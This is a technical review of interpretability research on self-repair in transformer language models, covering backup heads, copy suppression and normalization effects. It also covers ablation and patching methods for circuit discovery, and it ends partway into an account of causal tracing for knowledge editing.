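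The average for a head hides even larger differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear self-repair on average, but on some tokens there was almost none, and on others the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. A third head, number 14 in layer 20, often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much the logit changed. They picked these heads by hand, so the plots don't show how common these patterns are.

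This variation makes self-repair hard to state as a percentage. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2 on one token and 0.01 on another, and self-repair is 1 on the first and −0.1 on the second. The percentages are 50% and −1,000%, which average −475%, even though the model restored 0.9 of 2.01, or 45%, over the two tokens together. Rushing and Nanda therefore report self-repair mostly in logits. When they give a percentage, they limit each token's value to between 0% and 100%, which makes the average readable but hides overshooting and breakage.

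They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that standard ablations change a component's signal by a different amount on every prompt, which makes a fairly regular response look erratic. Their main evidence comes from four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on only one task, judging whether statements are true or false.

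Results from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, even without any ablation. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern.

### How an important head can look unimportant

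In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to a logit difference of 2.57. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would see the logit difference fall by only 0.28 and might conclude that these heads account for about a tenth of the model's performance on the task.

Ablation can also make the backups look unimportant, because they do little while the name movers are present, and removing one from the intact model has little effect. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so adding up single ablations would miss nearly half of the group's effect.

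Automated searches could make this mistake on a large scale. If a program repeatedly deletes the component whose removal does the least damage, it could delete a name mover early on and then have to keep the backups that replaced it. The resulting circuit would perform the task, but not in the way the intact model does. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect while working on automated ablation, and warn that ranking components by the damage from removing them doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works.

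Rushing and Nanda ask whether a fully repaired head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. To explain how the model arrived at "Mary" on a particular run, a researcher should count the name movers as important, because their output raised the logit. But someone who wants to stop the model from doing the task should not expect ablating them to do much. The same applies to a developer who ablates a head to remove an unwanted behaviour, so the developer should test the behaviour afterwards even if the head's direct effect was large.

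### Does circuit discovery survive?

Rushing and Nanda partly defend ablation, arguing that researchers can decide which components belong in a circuit without knowing the exact effect of each. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate may not change the decision. Suppose two heads have true effects of 2.0 and 1.5, while all others are below 0.05. If self-repair hides 70% of the two large effects, they still measure 0.6 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.1 would select the same circuit with or without self-repair. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that automated ablation still picks up some signal because compensation is usually incomplete.

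This works less well for heads near the threshold, because self-repair differs from head to head. Suppose one head has a true effect of 0.3, of which self-repair hides 80%, and another has a true effect of 0.12 and no self-repair. Their measured effects would be 0.06 and 0.12, so the threshold of 0.1 would exclude the more important head and include the less important one. Such differences are plausible, since Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that induction heads and previous token heads don't undergo self-repair at all.

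The defence also depends on repair being incomplete, and the evidence for that comes largely from averages over ordinary text. Researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks with very similar prompts, where repair can be close to complete or even overshoot, as Rushing and Nanda acknowledge. Repair reached 89% on the IOI task. At that level, a head with a true effect of 0.8 would have a measured effect of only 0.09, which is below the threshold.

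Backup heads are a harder problem, because their effect in the intact model really is small. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would also include many heads that have nothing to do with the task. To tell backup heads from unrelated ones, researchers have to ablate the main heads and then measure the remaining heads again.

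## Why other components compensate for an ablated head

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling. A model in normal use never loses an attention head, so any parameters that protect it against such a loss seem wasted. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which don't require another component to take over the ablated head's function.

### Normalization

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

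change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the boost to the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's direct effect, which the rescaling slightly magnifies. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so normalization alone makes up for almost half of the loss.

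Rushing and Nanda think the vector gets shorter because components often write in similar directions, especially when several of them promote the same token. A replacement output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. They checked one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The vector got shorter (S/S′ above 1) on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

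Zero ablation can raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token. If the ratio in the example were 1.05, the two terms would be +0.6 and −0.525, and the logit would increase by 0.075. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases for another head in the same layer.

Across several models, they estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. This rough figure again covers only the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect. Each token is capped at 100%, although on many tokens normalization restored more than the head had contributed. The average could therefore mean that normalization fully makes up for the head on 30% of these tokens and does little on the rest. The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair.

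Normalization matters most when a head's direct effect is small compared with the logit, so it can't explain the result on the IOI task. Gong and colleagues found that the name movers supplied 2.52 of a logit difference of 2.57. The formula subtracts the lost direct effect and multiplies the remainder by S/S′, and the remainder here is only 0.05. No realistic ratio could turn that into the 2.29 they measured after the ablation, so other components must have changed their output.

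### Erasure and copy suppression

Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones write, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, their combined contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the head's direct effect was x. The measured self-repair is the difference, 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It happens only if the later component responds to the head itself. If both respond to some earlier signal, the subtraction remains when the head is removed.

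If an ablation leaves the output unchanged, we can't tell whether another component replaced the lost contribution or had been erasing it all along. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals u. If f is always −x, it erases x, and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is ablated, it replaces x, and y is always u. Their Chinchilla model showed both patterns. When they ablated layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. When they ablated earlier layers, more of it came from later attention layers increasing their contributions.

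Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, is a well-studied case of erasure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love", which has just occurred. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

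The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten tokens whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, the head attends to a token more than to any other when the residual stream predicts that token. These checks use idealized inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on real text by removing everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They scored the result as

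effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_ablated

Here D is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the intact model's predictions and those after each intervention. The score was 76.9%, which is unusually high for a component of a language model, but it does not determine how strongly the head will suppress a token in a given context.

On the IOI task, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it, so when the name movers are ablated, 10.7 has much less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in every later head's contribution and found that 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which don't strongly oppose the answer before the ablation. The researchers found that these heads work by a different mechanism.

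MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablated head by lowering the correct logit less than before. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. The neuron that repaired the most had usually been lowering the correct logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole was raising it. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the last layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

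The neurons responsible for self-repair change from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher can't prevent self-repair by ablating a fixed list of neurons along with the head. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the repair and some reducing it, and their changes partly cancelled out. The top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair.

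### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative idea, iterative inference, to explain why a backup head would itself start doing more of the task, which neither normalization nor erasure accounts for. In iterative inference, each layer improves on a provisional answer in the residual stream. On the IOI task, the stream would contain a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and write a second signal that the copying is done. If that head were missing, the name would still need copying, and a later head would copy it.

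Rushing and Nanda looked for a "done" signal by adding a head's output back into its own input. This reduced the direct effect of one head in GPT-2 medium, and adding a larger multiple of the output reduced it further. But the same treatment increased the direct effect of other heads, which a "done" signal can't explain.

Researchers also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to copy names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. But this input leaves out the output of the name movers and of every component between them and the backups, so the procedure is effectively another ablation. It can't show whether the backups respond because the name hasn't been copied yet or because something that suppressed them is gone.

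Induction heads and previous token heads apparently lack self-repair, which counts against the idea. The S-inhibition heads depend on a chain of earlier heads, so it is also hard to see how several layers could each repeat their work. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs are too basic or too complex for heads to do iteratively. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which jobs those are.

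### Dropout in training

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected was the cause. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in other models trained without it. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. To test this, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in dropout.

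McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might have a similar effect, through what they call "natural dropout". If weight updates occasionally broke a component, training would favour networks that could cope with the damage.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, a later component always responds to an earlier one in fixed proportion, and ablation only reveals this existing response. To test this, they changed the earlier component's signal in steps instead of deleting it.

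They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in only one detail. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect.

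Suppose a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to v then gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The neuron's normal activation is a dose of 1 and its activation on the partner is a dose of −1. The midpoint is a dose of 0 and carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, then m is 2, and Δ is −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one:

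| Activation set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation therefore pushes the signal toward "false" instead of removing it. On the true statement, this makes the neuron indicate "false" more strongly than a real false statement would, while on the false statement it strengthens the correct signal. The dose also varies between pairs. For a pair with activations of 2.2 and 1.8, zeroing the neuron on the first statement would be a dose of −10.

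Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but for pairs with a small contrast the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resample ablation with another prompt from the same task gives a dose of 1 or −1 with almost equal probability. Uncontrolled doses may therefore explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported, although their experiments used ordinary text, where prompts don't come in such pairs.

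Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later units, mostly neurons, that write towards or away from words such as "true" and "wrong". They defined a unit's contribution E as the amount by which the margin falls when they replace the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

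One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has an "own" value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. The line predicts a contribution of −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. The measured values were about −0.76 in the intact model and +0.04 at a dose of −1. In an ordinary ablation study, this rise of 0.8 would count as self-repair, although the neuron's contribution to the right answer had only gone from negative to about zero.

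Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. The weights also partly predicted the size of a slope. Units whose input vectors lined up with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82.

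This evidence supports a smooth response better than a strictly linear one. The count of 68 comes from testing whether each slope is zero, which does not show that the response is straight. The new doses lay between the old ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. Zero ablation can easily produce a dose in that range, as in the table.

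### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit lie in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

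None of the seven heads had a contribution that stayed flat and then jumped, which is the pattern expected of a head that switches on only when the name movers fail. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups became more important gradually as they removed the name movers one by one.

Backups can be counterweights without having opposed the answer in the intact model, because a counterweight is defined by its slope. It can support the answer before an ablation and support it more afterwards. In Gong and colleagues' measurements, the eight backup name movers together already added 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation. A straight line is also compatible with iterative inference. If a head did more of a job when earlier heads had done less of it, its contribution would follow the same kind of line.

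Head 10.6 is harder to explain. Its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The two studies measured contributions differently and used different interventions. Changing the dose changes which of the two names the core promotes but leaves whatever the core writes for both names, whereas zero ablation removes everything. A backup head that responds to whether any name has been copied could therefore show no slope as the dose changes and still respond to the ablation, though neither study tested this.

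Ahmad and colleagues' account works well for copy suppression, but they acknowledge that they haven't ruled out backup components that are almost unconnected to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### How much does normalization explain?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues find that rescaling by normalization could alone account for at most 4.5% of the change in one later unit's contribution. The two results can both be right because the percentages are shares of different quantities.

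The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen whose contribution on true statements rose from −2.86 to +4.08 at the strongest dose, a change of 6.94. Normalization scaled contributions by 0.89 at that dose, which alone would have moved −2.86 to about −2.55, a shift equal to 4.5% of the total change. Multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative contribution positive. The audit covered one such neuron in each of three models.

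Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas a dose of −1 replaces one natural activation with another. At that dose, the rescaling factor stayed between 0.99 and 1.08, and normalization could explain at most 0.6% of the change in any of the three neurons. Stronger doses often lengthened the vector, which causes normalization to shrink contributions instead of boosting them.

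Both results can therefore be right, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization causes real self-repair when researchers delete a component. Accepting this undermines their claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because a head in the last layer of Pythia has no later components to act as counterweights. Researchers can exclude the effect of normalization by keeping the normalization factor at its original value during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda recommend.

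### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models can also give the right answer when the input text is damaged rather than the model. Garg and Beck (2026) studied this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, using prompts with missing, replaced or misspelled words on five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small transformers without MLP layers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 and then corrupted some of the numbers. These models often still predicted the next number correctly, although they had not been trained on corrupted sequences.

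Garg and Beck traced the recovery by patching activations from the clean sequence into the corrupted run. In the first layer of a 10-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the intact positions had more effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

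Garg and Beck call this related to self-repair but distinct from it. The distinction is sound because a sequence with one wrong number still contains the pattern in its other numbers, and an intact model can use those without any head compensating for another.

Ablating up to all eight heads in one layer barely reduced accuracy, on average across layers. This could be because later heads compensated or because the ablated heads weren't needed. Measuring each later head's direct effect on clean and corrupted text would show whether the heads that compensate for ablations also help with corrupted inputs.

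They fine-tuned the 10-layer model on sequences in which half of the numbers were corrupted. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted. The model could recover without training on corrupted sequences, but the training made recovery much stronger. This suggests that dropout may also strengthen self-repair without being necessary for it.

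## Finding backup heads and completing a circuit

Ablating one head at a time usually misses the heads that compensate for the name movers. In the simplest case, two heads feed a later component that needs a signal from only one of them. If a researcher ablates either head, the other still supplies the signal, so each has a measured effect of zero, even though ablating both destroys the output.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

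Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the later component needs both signals, and in an ADDER gate, each head contributes its own amount. They built all three in a toy transformer with two heads, whose outputs add up to x. The receiving component computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR, ReLU(x − 1) for AND and ReLU(x) for ADDER. Each head writes 1, except that B writes 1.5 in the ADDER gate:

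| Gate | Both heads present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers can also run the model on a corrupted text, where neither head carries the signal, and restore one head's output from the clean text. This is called denoising, and the usual procedure, corrupting one head in a clean run, is called noising. Restoring A alone takes the OR gate from 0 to 1 but leaves the AND gate at 0. Denoising therefore finds OR gates and misses AND gates, while noising does the reverse. Both find ADDER gates.

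An automated search that deletes components one by one will keep only one head of an OR gate. Which one it keeps depends on the order of deletion, so repeated runs can give different circuits. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients in the intact model miss both heads.

The usual test of a circuit doesn't detect the error. Researchers check whether the circuit is faithful, meaning that it can do the task with everything else ablated. A circuit with one head from each OR gate can pass this test, although a complete circuit would include both heads.

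Chen and colleagues propose running the search with both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only under noising, OR if it appears only under denoising, and ADDER if it appears under both. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the OR gates mostly combined heads of the same type, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the AND gates mostly combined heads of different types.

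Removing a circuit found in both directions damaged the model more than removing one with the same number of connections found by noising alone. The circuits found in both directions also varied less between runs. But they did the task no better by themselves, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If the noising search returns many more, the method will mislabel some ADDER connections as AND.

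### How interactions distort patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference between the two directions as an equation. If Y is the logit difference, then for any head

noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean text, head corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted text, head clean) − Y(corrupted)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

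The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean text. A head in the OR gate above has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so its interaction is −1. The interaction is +1 for a head in the AND gate and 0 for one in the ADDER gate.

They measured these quantities for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Name mover 9.9 had a denoising effect of +2.575, the largest of any head, and an interaction of −2.281. Its noising effect was therefore only +0.294, which ranked 12th. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

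Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. These heads only matter if later heads use their output, and a corrupted prompt has no repeated name for those later heads to act on. Noising ranks all nine heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one that high.

How far the two rankings disagree depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. Their rank correlation was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt used unrelated names but 0.92 when it only swapped the names. This is because an interaction tends to be small when the two prompts put the model in similar states, and it vanishes if the rest of the model responds linearly. But the rankings can agree and still be wrong. With swapped names, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

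Groups of heads also interact in ways that no score for a single head could predict. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in the published circuit. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because without the circuit those heads push the output towards the wrong name.

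### Gradient methods

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, or AtP, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways this estimate can miss an important component, one of which is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could move the attention elsewhere. The paper's improved method, also called AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that.

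The other problem is cancellation, which self-repair can cause. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and later layers respond with −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the response by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* deals with this using GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output:

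score = [1 / (L − 1)] × Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

When GradDrop blocks the compensating layer, the estimate returns to about 1.0, so the component no longer looks unimportant. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the problem, because cancellation often differs from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop mainly for studying a single pair of prompts.

GradDrop helps find heads whose removal other components compensate for. It is much less useful for finding dormant backup heads, because the gradients still come from the intact model, where those heads have little effect. AtP\* is also designed to approximate noising, so it tends to miss the same components.

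### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head twice. Their method, conditional co-ablation, requires a set of primary heads that the researcher already knows about, such as the name movers:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new logits.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and record the further change.
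4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

growth = E(change with primary heads removed) − E(change with primary heads present)

E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Ablating a head lowers only the first token's logit, by 0.25 when the primary heads are present and by 1 when they are gone. E is 0.01 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so the head's score, which is the growth in E, is 0.15. A head that lowered the logit by 1 in both cases would score zero, however important it was.

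The method needs two forward passes per candidate, plus two that all candidates share, and each pass covers the whole set of prompts. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, that makes 284 passes, or 283 if the researcher has already run the intact model. With 48 prompts, this took about six seconds on one GPU, and the method took six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the score identifies the eight known IOI backup heads. They measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup.

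| Ranking of heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, the best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, normalization frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth in effect after removing other, matched heads | 0.40 |

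For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these matched sets did not reveal the backups, so the growth is a response to losing the name movers in particular. Freezing normalization improved the ranking because it mainly reduced the growth of heads that aren't backups.

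Only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, so a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can still contain many mistakes near the top. Four of the top eight heads were known backups. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight known backups in the top 20, and applying the before-and-after comparison to AtP\* gave an AUC of 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing the two states, more than from the exact measure used.

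Two simpler measures of the intact model also distinguish the backups from other heads well. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, but this only shows that the heads are active together with the name movers, not that they respond when the name movers are ablated. Ranking heads by their attention to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96, but this works only if the researcher already knows what the backups attend to.

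The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by measuring heads' effects after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to define a second set of five heads, which attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. The AUC for this set was 0.983.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues got more mixed results when they ablated heads jointly. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. With the name movers ablated, head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs with those from prompts with other names, whereas Gong and colleagues used zeros, so whether a head counts as a backup may depend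 on the ablation method.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests on four types of primary heads, using three forms of prompt for each type. In each test, they compared each head's growth with the amount of repair it did. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only +0.123.

They also tried eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, ablating the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by growth. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.7. Choosing the ten heads with AtP\* did slightly better, at 6.9. One Qwen model with a factor of 22 raised both averages. This test doesn't show that the chosen heads are backups, since ablating heads that were important all along would also do damage.

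### Is the circuit complete?

A complete circuit should respond to an ablation in the same way as the whole model. To test this, Gong and colleagues remove the name movers from both and compare the losses:

incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

If the full model's logit difference falls by 0.3 and the circuit's falls by 0.8, the incompleteness is 0.5, and the circuit probably lacks some of the heads that compensate. (Chen and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, namely how much damage removing the circuit does to the model.)

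A circuit without the backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the most growth lowered it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads raised it to 0.50. The published circuit, with all eight known backups, scored 0.30.

But a low incompleteness score doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right heads. The eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed gave the lowest score of all, 0.18, though only one of them was a known backup. Gong and colleagues therefore checked whether ablating the name movers and their eight heads had the same effect as ablating the name movers and the known backups. They describe the match as close, but the logit difference was off by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

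A more direct test is to stop the suspected backups from responding. After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze a group of heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing the known backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the most growth lowered it by 0.90, so the response of those eight helps maintain the behaviour.

### Patching a direction instead of a component

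Researchers sometimes patch a single direction in a component's activations, such as one that might encode which name comes first. The patch can produce an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

In a toy model, the input x is either 1 or −1 and three hidden neurons have activations (x, x, 0). The output is the first activation plus twice the third, which equals x. The second neuron tracks the input but has no effect on the output. The third is zero for both inputs, although changing it would change the output. When the model runs on x = 1, patching the direction (0, 1, 1) with the activations for x = −1 changes the hidden activations from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) and the output from 1 to −1. The result appears to show where the model stores x, but the patch leaves the first neuron unchanged, and that is the only neuron that normally carries x to the output.

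In 2023, researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but isn't part of the IOI circuit. The researchers patched its activations between prompts that had the two names in different orders. Patching the whole layer raised the logit difference by about 0.4, but patching one direction, found by optimization, lowered it by about 1.3. The effect shrank by a factor of 3.3 when they left out the part of the direction that can't reach the output. That part plays the same role as the second neuron in the toy model. They also found such a direction in an MLP with random weights.

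The researchers called this an interpretability illusion but accepted that the name is a judgement call. The direction does control the output when something activates it, so patching can be said to have worked as intended. Critics objected that the definition would count some intuitive explanations as illusions. The disagreement is partly about what patching should establish. A dormant pathway is relevant to what a model could do under intervention, but it doesn't explain how the model handles ordinary text.

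### A working protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for studying a set of heads:

1. Choose corrupted prompts that keep the structure of the clean ones and remove the information under study. Check which heads the choice could hide, as swapping the names hides the induction heads.
2. Use resample ablation by default, average over many prompts, and repeat the main results with mean ablation. Use zero ablation for questions about deleting a head outright. As Ahmad and colleagues showed, setting an activation to zero can reverse a signal instead of removing it.
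3. Measure each head's direct effect and its effects under noising and denoising. A large gap between the last two means that the head's importance depends on other components. When patching a direction, patch the whole component too.
4. Run the ablations with normalization free and with it frozen. The free run shows what deleting the heads would do. The frozen run is better evidence that other components changed their output.
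5. Ablate the main heads together, then measure every remaining head again. Compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate effects.
6. With the main heads ablated, freeze the suspected backups at their intact outputs. Compare the further loss with that from several random groups of the same size. In Gong and colleagues' test, random groups lost 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a single group isn't enough.
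7. Check completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. Repeat this with different sets of removed heads, since a circuit can match the model on one set by luck.
8. Report the prompts, the type of ablation, whether normalization was frozen, the rule for calling a head a backup, and the results for random heads. Give effects in logits, with their spread across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average. Also state which heads a backup compensates for and on which task, because the label may not hold elsewhere.

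## Editing a factual association in a model's weights

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights permanently, unlike an ablation, which lasts for one run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used activation patching to find where a model recalls facts, then changed a single weight matrix there.

### Causal tracing

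Meng and colleagues call their patching procedure causal tracing. It is a form of denoising and takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
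3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. Everything after it recomputes.

The activation's indirect effect is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability for "Seattle" of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised that probability to 0.401, the indirect effect would be 0.4, or about 43% of the probability the noise removed.

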